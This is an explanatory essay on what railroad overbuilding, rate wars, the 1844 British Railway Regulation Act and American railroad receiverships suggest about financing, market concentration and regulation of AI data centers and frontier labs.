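# Lessons from railroad overbuilding and rate regulation for governing AI data centers and frontier labs

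## How railroads and AI data centers are built, paid for and priced

Private companies built most of the railroads of Britain and the United States during the nineteenth century, largely with money raised from others and often years before the traffic they hoped would repay it. Technology companies are now also spending on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), before the customers arrive. Building railroads this way led to bankruptcies, price wars, mergers and complaints about unfair charges, and governments responded with laws on prices, access and new construction. Some of the rules that lawyers and economists now propose for AI draw directly on this history.

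Railroads and AI data centers both require heavy spending before they earn anything, whether on track or on chips, cooling and power. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Both industries have raised part of their money from outside. Railroads sold bonds, which are tradable loans that pay a set rate of interest, while some AI data centers belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Ownership is also concentrated in both industries. By 1885 the Pennsylvania Railroad and its sister company controlled nearly 7,000 miles of line. Epoch AI estimates that five very large technology companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is the computing capacity,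 mostly specialized chips, that trains and runs AI models.

Many other businesses need what those few owners sell. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), a commentary on government guarantees for AI investment, bases much of its analogy on that dependence, because railroads and AI infrastructure both get part of their value from what other people build on them. But track from the 1880s was still covering its costs in the 1920s, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, and nobody expects a chip bought today to do so 40 years from now.

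### Two lines where one would do

A fixed cost stays the same however much a business sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a railroad between two cities pays $1,000,000 a year for upkeep and interest on its construction debt, whether its trains run full or empty. Each ton of freight it carries adds $1 in fuel and wages. If it carries a million tons a year, it spends $2,000,000, and a price of $2 a ton covers its costs.

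A second company sees the first charge well above $2 a ton for a few years, so it builds a parallel line with the same costs. Traffic stays at a million tons, and the two lines split it. Each spends $1,000,000 on interest and upkeep and $500,000 on carrying freight, so each needs $3 a ton to break even, up from $2 when there was one line.

The price will not stay at $3, though. Each line owes its million dollars regardless of traffic, so it gains from any ton that pays more than $1. If one line cuts its price to $2.90 and takes all the traffic, it makes $900,000 for the year and its rival loses $1,000,000. The rival therefore matches the cut. When both charge the same price, each loses $50,000 at $2.90, $500,000 at $2, and $950,000 at $1.10. A line that refuses to match loses $1,000,000 at any of these prices, so the cutting can continue almost to $1, where the freight pays nothing toward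 interest or upkeep.

The economist Arthur Hadley's *Railroad Transportation* (1885), published soon after several such rate wars, works through a similar example. A railroad carried 100,000 tons a month at 25 cents a ton, which covered 10 cents for running the trains, 5 cents for repairs and general expenses, and 10 cents for interest. A parallel railroad offered 20 cents, then 15, then 11, and the first railroad matched each cut. At 11 cents, it lost 14 cents a ton against its full cost, but it would have lost 15 cents by refusing the ton, because it still had to pay for repairs, general expenses and interest.

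Hadley contrasted this with two grocers. If one sells below cost, the other can stop selling for a while, save most of his expenses and wait for the first to run out of money. A railroad cannot wait like that, and its rival's bankruptcy does not end the competition. When a railroad became insolvent, its track remained and it went into receivership, in which a court kept the company running while it rearranged its debts. Because a railroad in receivership had stopped paying interest, it could carry freight at prices that would ruin a solvent neighbor.

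Actual prices moved much as the arithmetic predicts. Sending 100 pounds of first-class goods from Chicago to New York cost $1.88 in 1868 and 25 cents in the summer of 1869, after two rival systems had each gained control of a full route. At one point, railroads carried cattle between the two cities for a dollar a carload. Hadley thought the pattern extended beyond railroads. Pig iron in Philadelphia averaged $53.87 a ton in September 1872 and $17.62 over 1878, and for about six years ironmasters kept selling below cost because shutting down their furnaces would have ended their business altogether.

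Managers' simplest way out was to agree with rivals to hold prices at, say, $3 a ton, but every party to such an agreement had a reason to cheat. If one of the imaginary lines quietly refunds 50 cents a ton to a shipper with 100,000 tons, it gains $250,000 of revenue for $100,000 of extra cost without changing its published price. The encyclopedia entry *Railroad Rate Wars* defines rebates like this one as special low rates for favored customers, usually kept secret. Rebates often went to the shippers who needed them least, because large firms could threaten to send their freight another way. This hurt those firms' competitors. Hadley observed that a five-cent difference in the freight on a bushel of wheat hardly affected the price of bread but could put a miller out of business.

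Because railroads broke their price agreements, they formed pools, which divided traffic or earnings among the members. Three roads of nearly equal length between Chicago and Omaha did so in 1870, and their pool kept its original form until 1884. In the South, a road that carried more than its share handed over the extra receipts, minus an allowance for expenses. The pool deliberately set that allowance too low, so that no road would profit from exceeding its share. American courts generally would not enforce these contracts, so a pool lasted only while its members preferred it to a rate war. The big lines between the Midwest and the Atlantic ports ended a rate war in 1877, fought again in 1881, settled in 1882 and were fighting again in 1884.

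Merger was the more durable solution. A single owner of both imaginary lines could close one, save $1,000,000 a year, and face no rival who might push the price back down. The example is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could, because moving a million tons costs $2,000,000 on one line and $3,000,000 on two. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) states the general condition as C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a quantity, Q is total output, and Q1 and Q2 are the parts that two firms would each produce. The condition depends on volume. If traffic doubled and each line could hold only a million tons, a single owner would need both lines and would have no cost advantage over two.

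Hadley kept the term "natural monopoly" for places where competition was physically impossible, such as a city with one source of water, and called combinations like the railroads' "industrial" monopolies. But he reported in 1885, two years before Congress banned pools, that most serious students already saw railroads as a sort of natural monopoly. The sequence in Dobbin's *The Origins of Economic Principles* is therefore too neat. Dobbin argues that analysts based their labels on what the law had produced, calling railroads "naturally cooperative" while federal law favored price fixing, and "naturally monopolistic" after it banned cartels and railroads merged to escape the rate wars. Heavy fixed costs made price competition unstable, but Dobbin's broader point that the law influenced what replaced it still holds. In the imaginary case, two lines that may lawfully pool have less reason to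 merge.

### Cheap junctions and dear towns

When a price war on a route between two cities left railroads unable to cover their interest, they raised the money where they faced no competition. Suppose each imaginary line also serves farming towns that no other railroad reaches. Competition holds the city-to-city price at $1.20 a ton, so a line's 500,000 tons of that traffic bring in only $100,000 above the cost of carrying them. The towns have to cover the other $900,000 of interest. If they ship 300,000 tons a year at the same carrying cost, they pay $4 a ton, of which $1 covers carrying and $3 goes toward interest.

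A short haul to Minneapolis or Chicago from a town served by only one railroad might cost up to twice as much per unit of weight as a longer haul on a route with competing carriers, according to Brookings.

Farmers saw this as extortion, and Hadley agreed that a railroad without a competitor charged what it pleased. But he also thought some services could exist only with unequal prices. In his example, oyster growers at the end of a line in Delaware could afford at most a dollar per 100 pounds to reach the Philadelphia market, and at that price they filled only half a car, too little to cover the cost of running it. A larger oyster ground farther on could already ship to market by another route for a dollar. Bringing its oysters to the line cost about 25 cents, so the railroad matched the dollar total by charging 75 cents, and filled the car. The first growers were furious at paying a third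 more for the same trip. But the railroad would have lost money on a full car at 75 cents or a half-empty one at a dollar, so the growers accepted the higher price to keep the car.

The argument works for that car, but it does not prove that any given town's rate was necessary to keep a line open. Hadley conceded that shortsighted managers often flagrantly exaggerated such differences.

### The AI supply chain

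AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traced this chain for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the application that customers see, and it used GPT-4, the trained model that produces the answers. GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service that rents out computing over the internet. Azure relied on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Those chips sit in data centers, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so power companies are also part of the chain.

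Only a few firms design the most advanced chips. Nvidia leads, and Google and Amazon design some for their own use. Most data center capacity for AI belongs to the hyperscalers, alongside younger specialists such as CoreWeave. Cloud services are somewhat less concentrated. Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and expects consolidation among them.

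Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models. They sell finished products such as chatbots, as well as access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Application companies build on both API and downloadable models, and are by far the most numerous group in the chain.

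Several companies operate at more than one level, Google most of all. It holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and its own chips supply around three quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Company | Chips and data centers | Share of cloud market, third quarter of 2026 | AI models |
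|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns data centers, mostly with its own chips | 16% | Google DeepMind, a frontier lab |
| Amazon | Owns data centers, with Nvidia's chips and its own | 26% | In-house lab, behind the leaders |
| Microsoft | Owns data centers and rents extra capacity | 19% | In-house lab, behind the leaders |
| Meta | Owns data centers and rents extra capacity | No cloud division | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
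| SpaceX | Owns data centers | 3% | xAI, which it acquired in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Owns little, rents mainly from Amazon and Google | 2% | Frontier lab |
| OpenAI | Owns little, rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | About 1% | Frontier lab |

Some labs therefore rent computing power from their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic while its DeepMind unit sells rival models, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. In a close parallel, a combination of railroads in Pennsylvania's anthracite region owned about three quarters of the coal fields and became notorious for crushing small mine owners by denying them transport. A company that supplies its competitors always has a motive to favor its own business, but how far it acts on that motive depends partly on how much it earns from supplying them.

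Data centers and AI labs, like railroads, have high fixed costs and low costs for each additional use. A data center's owner pays for the building and chips no matter how much they are used, and running an idle chip for an extra hour costs little beyond electricity. A lab pays to train a model before the model has any customers, and each answer then costs little by comparison. Goldstein and Salib accept the similarity to railroads but reject the conclusion that AI is a natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman think it may be one.

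The railroad comparison fits the labs only loosely. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to answering users, with the other half going to research and training. The compute needed to answer users grows with demand, unlike a railroad's interest payments. A railroad-style price war also requires idle capacity, but spending on cloud services rose 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

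The closest AI equivalent to a town served by a single railroad is a customer that has built its software around one supplier and would find it expensive to switch. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists such high switching costs among the causes of what he calls functional monopoly.

### Three questions for each railroad remedy

Governments regulated railroads and other utilities for several reasons, which can conflict. Sitaraman's list includes preventing destructive competition, in which prices fall too low to sustain the service, and monopoly abuses, in which prices rise too high. It also includes equal treatment of similar customers and service to places that a company would rather skip. A rule that sets minimum prices may protect competing railroads from a rate war without helping a farmer who is served by a single railroad.

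Anyone who proposes a railroad remedy for AI therefore has to say what problem it was meant to solve, such as ruinous price cutting, high charges, favoritism or wasteful construction. They also have to show whether AI has that problem, and at which level of the chain, because a cloud company and an application developer may need quite different rules, or one of them may need none. Finally, they have to consider the remedy's side effects. Some American lawmakers, for example, tried to hold railroad profits down by limiting dividends, the payments a company makes to its shareholders. Hadley thought the limits rarely lowered freight bills, because managers who could not pay out the extra income found it easier to increase expenses than to cut rates.

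## Britain's railway mania and the 1844 Railway Act

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843, and many observers thought the network was nearly complete. Over the next five years Parliament authorized almost 9,800 more miles. Each railway company needed its own Act of Parliament, mainly to force landowners to sell it their land, so Parliament could set conditions on every new line. In August 1844, early in the boom, it passed the Railway Regulation Act, which let the Treasury cut fares on very profitable new lines or buy new lines outright, but only after 21 years.

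### The boom of 1843 to 1850

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, traced the boom through these figures:

| Year | Miles authorized | Miles open | Capital invested to date | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £67.5 million | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £77.5 million | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
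| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £126.3 million | £7.5 million | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £167.3 million | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £204.4 million | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 |

Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of national output and nearly as much as the government's budget. Promoters estimated that the 8,000 miles authorized from 1844 to 1846 would cost £154 million, and about half of those miles were open by the end of 1850. By then few shareholders wanted to keep building, but they had spent so much that a small return on a finished line looked better than nothing.

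Share prices began falling long before construction stopped. The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) peaked at 1,984 on August 8, 1845 and bottomed at 673 on April 19, 1850, a fall of two thirds. Dividends lagged behind prices. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012), the average dividend at railways already in operation was 4.4% of the shares' face value at the start of 1843, 7.3% in July 1847 and 2.9% at the end of 1850. Over the next two decades, dividends barely returned to their pre-boom level.

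The way companies sold shares magnified these swings. A subscriber paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest in installments, known as calls, as construction went on. Suppose a subscriber pays a £5 deposit on a £50 share. If investors then value the fully paid share at £55, the part-paid one is worth about £10, because its holder still owes £45. A 10% rise has doubled the subscriber's money. If investors value the fully paid share at £45, the part-paid one is worth nothing, and the company can still demand the remaining £45. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that small deposits allowed many schemes to raise money at once, and that the later calls pushed prices down.

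### Why investors misjudged the returns

Campbell and Turner found that women and clergymen pledged just 1.2% of the capital in the subscriber lists that railway companies had to submit to Parliament, while merchants pledged 30.7%. Victorian satirists had blamed the mania on widows, clergymen and other innocents. The investments of people promoting new lines performed no better than other subscribers' on the first day of trading and tended to do worse in the long run, so the promoters did not profit at the others' expense. The list from the peak of the boom names only people who pledged £2,000 or more, however, and subscribers could sell to others before the crash. Great Western Railway shareholder records show that women and inexperienced investors bought late and held through the fall more often than merchants did. Still, experienced people supplied most of the money for the new lines,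 so inexperience cannot explain why investors funded so many of them.

Odlyzko thinks simple arithmetic should have deterred investors. At the height of the boom, enthusiasts expected a network of about 20,000 miles at £20,000 a mile, for a total of £400 million. Investors hoped for a 10% annual return, or £40 million in profit a year. If running the trains took a third of revenue, the railways would need to bring in £60 million a year by the early 1850s. Their revenue was about £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

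Investors could also have used an existing forecasting method to see that projected revenues were too high. Consultants called traffic takers estimated a proposed line's passengers by counting the people who traveled the same route by stagecoach and doubling the number. This method had predicted the revenues of the 1830s lines well. Odlyzko applied it to the whole country, where stagecoaches had carried passengers about 358 million miles in 1834. Twice that distance at two pence a mile gives £6 million a year in fares, and freight in its usual proportion brings the total to about £9 million. Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines, added to the revenue of the existing ones, came to at least £24 million. Odlyzko suspects that competing lines had each counted the same passengers.

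The £9 million total was too low because the method ignored economic growth, and the railways actually earned £14.4 million in 1851. But it showed that the forecasts for individual lines could not all come true. Few people made the comparison. Skeptics at *The Times* and *The Economist* mostly asked how the country would fund construction and gave little thought to how many passengers the lines would attract.

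Campbell judged the investors less harshly, concluding that they could see about two years ahead and priced shares sensibly on that basis. He compared the dividend yields of railways and other large companies in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Judged by current dividends alone, railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappeared when he allowed for how much dividends actually grew over the next two years, but it returned for 41 weeks when he allowed for six years of growth. In his view, investors could not easily have foreseen the potato blight of 1845, the financial crisis of 1847 or how many competing lines Parliament would approve.

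Campbell and Odlyzko agree that investors misjudged the railways' long-run prospects but disagree about whether investors could have known better. Campbell's main test covers railways that were already running, whose dividends kept rising until 1847, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of miles of new line, where Odlyzko's case is stronger. Both cite a shareholders' inquiry at one company, the York and North Midland, and report that its lines from before the boom earned 7% or more and those authorized in 1846 earned less than 0.1%, but they give very different figures for the lines of 1845 (4.15% in Odlyzko, 0.6% in Campbell).

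### What the Act of 1844 provided

The Act came out of a parliamentary committee led by William Gladstone, then the minister for trade and later prime minister. The committee wanted the government's options to open after 15 years, according to The Peel Web's *The Select Committee of 1844 on Railways*, but Parliament lengthened the wait to 21 years. Under the Irish Statute Book's text of the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, the wait began on the January 1 after Parliament authorized a line, so the earliest options opened in January 1866.

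Section 1 of the Act applied if a line's profits available for dividends had averaged 10% or more of its paid-up share capital over the previous three years. The Treasury could then set new fares and freight charges at a level it judged likely to bring profits down to 10%, but the government had to make up any shortfall below 10% for as long as those charges applied. For another 21 years, the Treasury needed the company's consent to change the charges again or withdraw the guarantee.

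Section 2 let the Treasury buy a line, whatever its profits, for 25 times its average annual profit over the previous three years. If shareholders had paid £1,000,000 into a line that earned £90,000, £100,000 and £110,000 in those years, its average profit would be £100,000 and the price £2,500,000, or two and a half times what they put in. The British government then paid about 3% on its long-term debt, so interest on that sum would cost about £75,000 a year, less than the line's profit. If the line had averaged only £40,000, the formula would give £1,000,000, but the company could ask arbitrators to add something for its future prospects because its 4% return on shareholders' money was below 10%.

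The Act barred the Treasury from buying a line while revised fares were in force, unless the company agreed. Otherwise, the Treasury could have cut fares to lower the purchase price. For example, if the same line averaged £150,000 in annual profit, its price would be £3,750,000. Cutting fares until profit fell to £100,000 before buying would save the Treasury £1,250,000.

Section 3 weakened the options further by exempting every line authorized before the 1844 session, and those lines already joined most of the main cities. It also let a company that was losing a branch require the Treasury to buy the parent railway too. Under Section 4, the Treasury could not give notice until Parliament had passed another Act to provide the money, so the 1844 Act left the decision to use the options to a later Parliament.

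The cheap-train rules in Section 6 took effect without a further vote. Companies had to run at least one third-class train each way every weekday, stopping at all stations on request and averaging at least 12 miles an hour including stops. They could charge no more than a penny a mile, and the carriages had to have seats and protection from the weather. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to £20 a day, while fares that met them were exempt from passenger tax. The rules also applied to older companies once they obtained any extension or amendment of their powers, which many of them wanted during the boom.

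### What became of the options and the cheap trains

No government ever used either option. The fare option applied only to lines earning a 10% return, and few came close after the boom. Buying lines would have required a large sum from Parliament, and by 1866 many of the lines open to purchase belonged to companies whose older routes were exempt. A Royal Commission, an official inquiry that sat from 1865 to 1867, advised leaving railways to private companies rather than having the state buy them. The options had not deterred investors either. According to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022), a second boom in that decade added about as many miles as the first, helped by opaque accounts and looser regulation.

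The 10% threshold may even have encouraged speculation. James Morrison, a member of Parliament who campaigned for lower fares, complained that the debates and legislation of 1844 had led people to treat 10% as a nearly guaranteed return, although the Act's guarantee applied only after the Treasury had cut a line's fares. Odlyzko warns that Morrison would use any argument that helped his cause, and a few lines had already been paying 10%. Still, investors did have 10% in mind.

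Mergers soon changed the industry that the Act was meant to govern. The *Railway Times* listed 64 railways in the first week of 1843, but only 25 established companies remained in its tables by the end of 1850. Most of the companies founded during the boom had also lost their independence by then. An Act of 1921 combined almost all the remaining companies into four, and the state took over those four in 1948 under a new law with its own terms of compensation.

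The cheap trains had more effect, though many companies ran them very early or very late because they feared that second-class passengers would switch to a decent third class. They did this even though the Board of Trade had the power to approve starting times. A penny a mile was still expensive for working people. Third-class traffic on the ten largest railways rose 187% between 1843 and 1846, against 33% for first class. The Act accounts for only part of this rise, because the economy was growing and companies were cutting fares generally. In 1883 Parliament required more cheap trains and ended the tax on all fares of up to a penny a mile.

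### Writing an option into AI permits

A government could copy the basic idea of the 1844 Act when it grants something an AI company needs, such as permission to build a data center or the use of public land. In return, the company would give the government the right to limit its prices later, or to buy the site at a price set by formula. Companies would still choose what to build and where, which matters if Odlyzko (2016) is right that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network. These rights would also cost the government little until it used them. By contrast, a US Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) would make certain AI companies hand over half their equity at once.

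A 21-year wait would make a purchase option like this nearly worthless for AI. On the 1844 timetable, an option attached to a permit granted in 2026 would open in January 2048. Chips do not last as long as track, so by then the government would be buying land, a building and a power connection. To get useful chips, it would need an option that opened within a few years, and investors would probably want something in return, as railway shareholders got a 10% guarantee. The price formula would also need to change. If an AI company's profits went from $1 billion to $2 billion to $6 billion over three years, the 1844 formula would set a price of $75 billion, only 12.5 times the latest year's profit. If the company made no profit, the formula would give zero and arbitrators would have to set the whole price.

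The legislature also has to approve the money when the permit is granted, or a later one can let the option lapse, as Parliament did. A duty that starts on opening day avoids that problem. For example, a permit could require a data center to sell a fixed share of its computing time to public researchers at a capped price. The permit would have to specify the type of chip and the hours of access. Otherwise the owner could offer its oldest machines in the middle of the night, much as railway companies did with their cheap trains.

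## American overbuilding, bankruptcy and consolidation, 1862 to 1904

Britain's Parliament approved each railway line and kept a right to buy some of them later, while the United States Congress subsidized companies to build a railroad to the Pacific. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 chartered the Union Pacific Railroad to lay track west from the Missouri River, across land that Native nations held and that produced almost no freight. The company received public land and government loans for each mile it finished, regardless of shipping demand.

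### Paying for lines that had no traffic

The government granted land in alternate squares and kept the others, which it expected the railroad to make more valuable. The Act of 1862 gave ten square miles for each mile of track, and Congress raised this to twenty in 1864. At $2.50 an acre, twenty square miles (12,800 acres) might bring in $32,000 for each mile of track, but only once settlers arrived to buy the land. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted railroads about 130 million acres, an area larger than California.

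Loans brought cash sooner. The government lent the Union Pacific government bonds, from $16,000 a mile on the plains to $48,000 a mile in the mountains, and the company sold them to investors. The 1864 law let the company borrow an equal sum from private lenders, whose claims ranked ahead of the government's.

Most other lines had no federal aid, though states and towns often gave them money or tax exemptions. Their builders sold bonds, many to Europeans. Bonds supplied more than three quarters of the money for the construction boom, partly because stock markets were still small, according to the historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. A railroad can skip a dividend in a bad year, but it has to pay interest on its bonds. Controlling shareholders had often put in little of their own cash, so they could borrow heavily and leave most of the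 risk to bondholders.

Railroad directors could also profit from construction even if the finished line lost money. They would form a construction company, hire it to build their own railroad, and pay it far more than the work cost. Crédit Mobilier of America was the Union Pacific's construction company, and its leading shareholders ran the railroad. A House committee later calculated that the railroad had paid its contractors about $94 million for work that cost them about $51 million.

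The arrangement also got around the law, which required the Union Pacific to sell its shares at their face value of $100 when few investors would pay that much. Suppose a stretch of track cost $50,000 to build. Crédit Mobilier billed the railroad $90,000, used $40,000 of the payment to buy 400 shares at $100, and passed them to its own shareholders, who could sell them for perhaps $30 each. The insiders then gained $12,000, not the $40,000 the shares were worth on paper, so the committee's figures overstate what they made. But the railroad had still issued $90,000 of securities for track that cost $50,000.

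Oakes Ames, a congressman and a leading shareholder, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress for less than they were worth. A New York newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured him the next year. By 1870 the Union Pacific's shares and bonds came to $104,561 a mile, according to the economist Stuart Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908). About a quarter of that was the government's loan.

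Railroad building came in bursts. The table totals the yearly figures in *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Years | Miles added | Busiest year | Slowest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 to 1869 | 12,736 | 4,615 (1869) | 1,177 (1865) |
| 1870 to 1879 | 39,712 | 7,379 (1871) | 1,711 (1875) |
| 1880 to 1889 | 74,720 | 12,876 (1887) | 2,975 (1885) |
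| 1890 to 1899 | 29,542 | 5,427 (1890) | 1,654 (1896) |

Railroads that reported their earnings operated 44,614 miles in 1871 and 125,185 in 1886, as Cain, in *Road mileage operated by railroads*, records.

### Jay Cooke and the panic of 1873

The Northern Pacific was to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Congress had given it land but no loans, so it depended on Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, who had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. Cooke promised to raise $100 million. By the beginning of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of its track.

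The 1870 war between France and Prussia disrupted the European markets where American railroads borrowed. Many companies had built duplicate lines or lines through thinly settled states, and by the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the country's 350 railroads were paying dividends. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would sell American railroad bonds only with a federal guarantee. Jay Cooke then lent the Northern Pacific money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time, even though the railroad could not repay him for years.

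On September 18, 1873, New York's largest banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, Ahamed reports, a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. By an often repeated count, 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. The federal government did not yet collect yearly railroad statistics, so no official figure exists for the share of mileage in receivership.

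The slump lasted until 1879, the longest contraction in the American record. Railroad building fell from 5,870 miles in 1872 to 1,711 in 1875, which hurt the ironworks and laborers that depended on it. But historians disagree about how much of the depression the railroads caused. Building had already peaked in 1871, two years before the panic. In a passage from *1873* quoted in The Spectator, Ahamed argues that the panic could have been a minor setback if the major powers had not "simultaneously blundered" by overhauling their currencies at a bad moment. The historian Harold James, reviewing the book in the IMF's *When Globalization Unravels* (2026), notes another explanation, that steamships brought cheap farm goods to market, which lowered prices and hurt farmers but helped people in cities.

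The Northern Pacific's bondholders exchanged all their bonds for shares in 1875. The railroad opened its line to the Pacific in 1883 and went bankrupt again in 1893.

### The failures of 1893

After 1873, railroads resumed borrowing and building, often into each other's territory. The Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe issued $129 million of new stocks and bonds between 1884 and 1889 while its net earnings fell sharply. By 1893 many large railroads had almost nothing left after paying interest and rent. The figures below, from Daggett, show where each $100 of income went that year.

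| Railroad | Running costs | Interest, rent and other fixed charges | Left over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Pacific | $59.25 | $43.55 | None, a $2.80 deficit | Receivership |
| Union Pacific | $59.66 | $43.18 | None, a $2.84 deficit | Receivership |
| Erie | $64.91 | $32.12 | $2.96 | Receivership |
| Great Northern | $50.44 | $34.54 | $15.01 | Stayed solvent |
| Illinois Central | $61.92 | $25.84 | $12.23 | Stayed solvent |
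| New York Central | $68.79 | $20.84 | $10.36 | Stayed solvent |

The New York Central spent a larger share of its income on running trains than the Northern Pacific did, but it owed less than half as much in fixed charges. Daggett compared seven railroads that failed with seven that did not, and found that the survivors had higher running costs on average but were safer because they owed less.

Short-term debt made matters worse. Railroads that could not cover their bills or had bought other lines borrowed on notes they had to renew every few months or years. The Atchison had $16 million of such debt in 1893 and the Northern Pacific $15 million. The president of the Philadelphia & Reading reportedly paid an average of 9% on the loans he used to buy shares in New England railroads. When investors panicked in 1893, partly because they feared the United States would abandon the gold standard,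 lenders stopped renewing the notes.

The business weekly Bradstreet's counted 74 new railroad receiverships in 1893, covering 32,379 miles. The Atchison entered receivership in the last week of the year. Including railroads that had failed earlier, courts were running 126 companies with 43,047 miles of line, or 24% of the country's mileage. Nine large systems accounted for more than 30,000 of those miles.

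The same weekly estimated that over a million more people were out of work than a year earlier. Iron output had fallen by more than 40%, and banks that suspended business in the first eleven months owed about $169 million, 28 times the figure for the same months of 1892. These figures cover the whole panic, which the railroads helped cause and also suffered from. *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929* (Daniel Schiffman, 2001) concludes that railroads' reliance on debt contributed to the crises that began in 1857, 1873 and 1893.

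### How receivership worked

American judges adapted an older court procedure and put insolvent railroads into receivership, instead of letting lenders seize and sell the property as they usually could. They did this because rails and bridges are worth far more as part of a working line than as scrap, and because whole towns depended on the trains.

A receivership began when a creditor, sometimes one friendly to the managers, asked a court to appoint a receiver. The court barred other creditors from seizing engines or track. The receiver, who might be one of the railroad's own executives, ran the trains and stopped paying interest on most of the old debt.

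A bankrupt railroad still needed money for wages, coal and repairs, but nobody would lend if older creditors were paid first. Courts therefore let receivers issue certificates that ranked ahead of existing bonds, which the finance scholar Peter Tufano (1997), in *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation*, calls "supersenior" financing. Suppose a railroad owes its bondholders $50 million but would sell for $40 million, or $30 million if its bridges wash out. A receiver borrows $2 million to repair the bridges. If the line then sells for $40 million, the new lenders get their $2 million first and the bondholders get $38 million, which is $8 million more than they would get if the bridges washed out. If the receiver wastes the money, though, the bondholders bear the loss.

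Meanwhile the bondholders and shareholders bargained. They were scattered across America and Europe, so they formed committees, often one for each kind of bond. By April 1895 the Union Pacific had at least fifteen committees. Holders of the safest bonds argued that their claims were fully covered and that others should bear the cuts. Holders of riskier bonds wanted everyone to give something up and shareholders to contribute cash.

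When enough bondholders agreed on a plan, the court ordered a foreclosure sale. Few outsiders could afford a whole railroad, so a bondholders' committee usually bought it, paying largely with the bonds that its members had handed over. The court set a minimum bid, known as the upset price. If that was $10 million for a line with $50 million of bonds, a bondholder who rejected the plan could expect about 20 cents on the dollar in cash. A low minimum put strong pressure on reluctant bondholders to join.

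The committee's new company then issued new securities to everyone who had joined. Shareholders generally had to pay to keep a stake. Northern Pacific shareholders owed $15 a share when the shares sold for $1.50, and Reading shareholders owed $20 when theirs sold for $2.50. Most had little choice, because refusing meant losing their entire investment. Six months after the reorganizations were complete, Northern Pacific shares sold for $13.25 and Reading shares for $22.25, so those who paid had recovered most or nearly all of what they put in.

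### Morgan and the new railroad finance

J. Pierpont Morgan's bank had sold American railroad bonds to British investors, and in the 1890s it reorganized several of the largest failures, including the Erie, the Reading, the Northern Pacific and the lines that became the Southern Railway. Other bankers used similar methods to reorganize the Union Pacific and the Baltimore & Ohio.

The reorganizers mainly wanted to bring fixed interest below what a railroad earned in its worst years. The Union Pacific's lowest net earnings on record were $4,315,077, so its new bonds carried interest of $4,000,000 a year. The reorganizers replaced part of the old debt with preferred shares, which pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, though the railroad can skip it in a bad year. A holder of the Union Pacific's old 6% bonds exchanged a $1,000 bond paying $60 a year for a $1,000 bond paying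 4%, or $40, and $500 of preferred shares paying up to 4%, or $20. He could still receive $60 in a good year, but the railroad had to pay only $40.

Across the seven large reorganizations of 1893 to 1898 that Daggett studied, fixed charges fell by 31%, from $66.0 million to $45.6 million a year. The Northern Pacific's fell by half, but the Erie's by only 6%. The total face value of the railroads' stocks and bonds rose by about a third on average, because reorganizers could give creditors large amounts of securities on which payment was optional.

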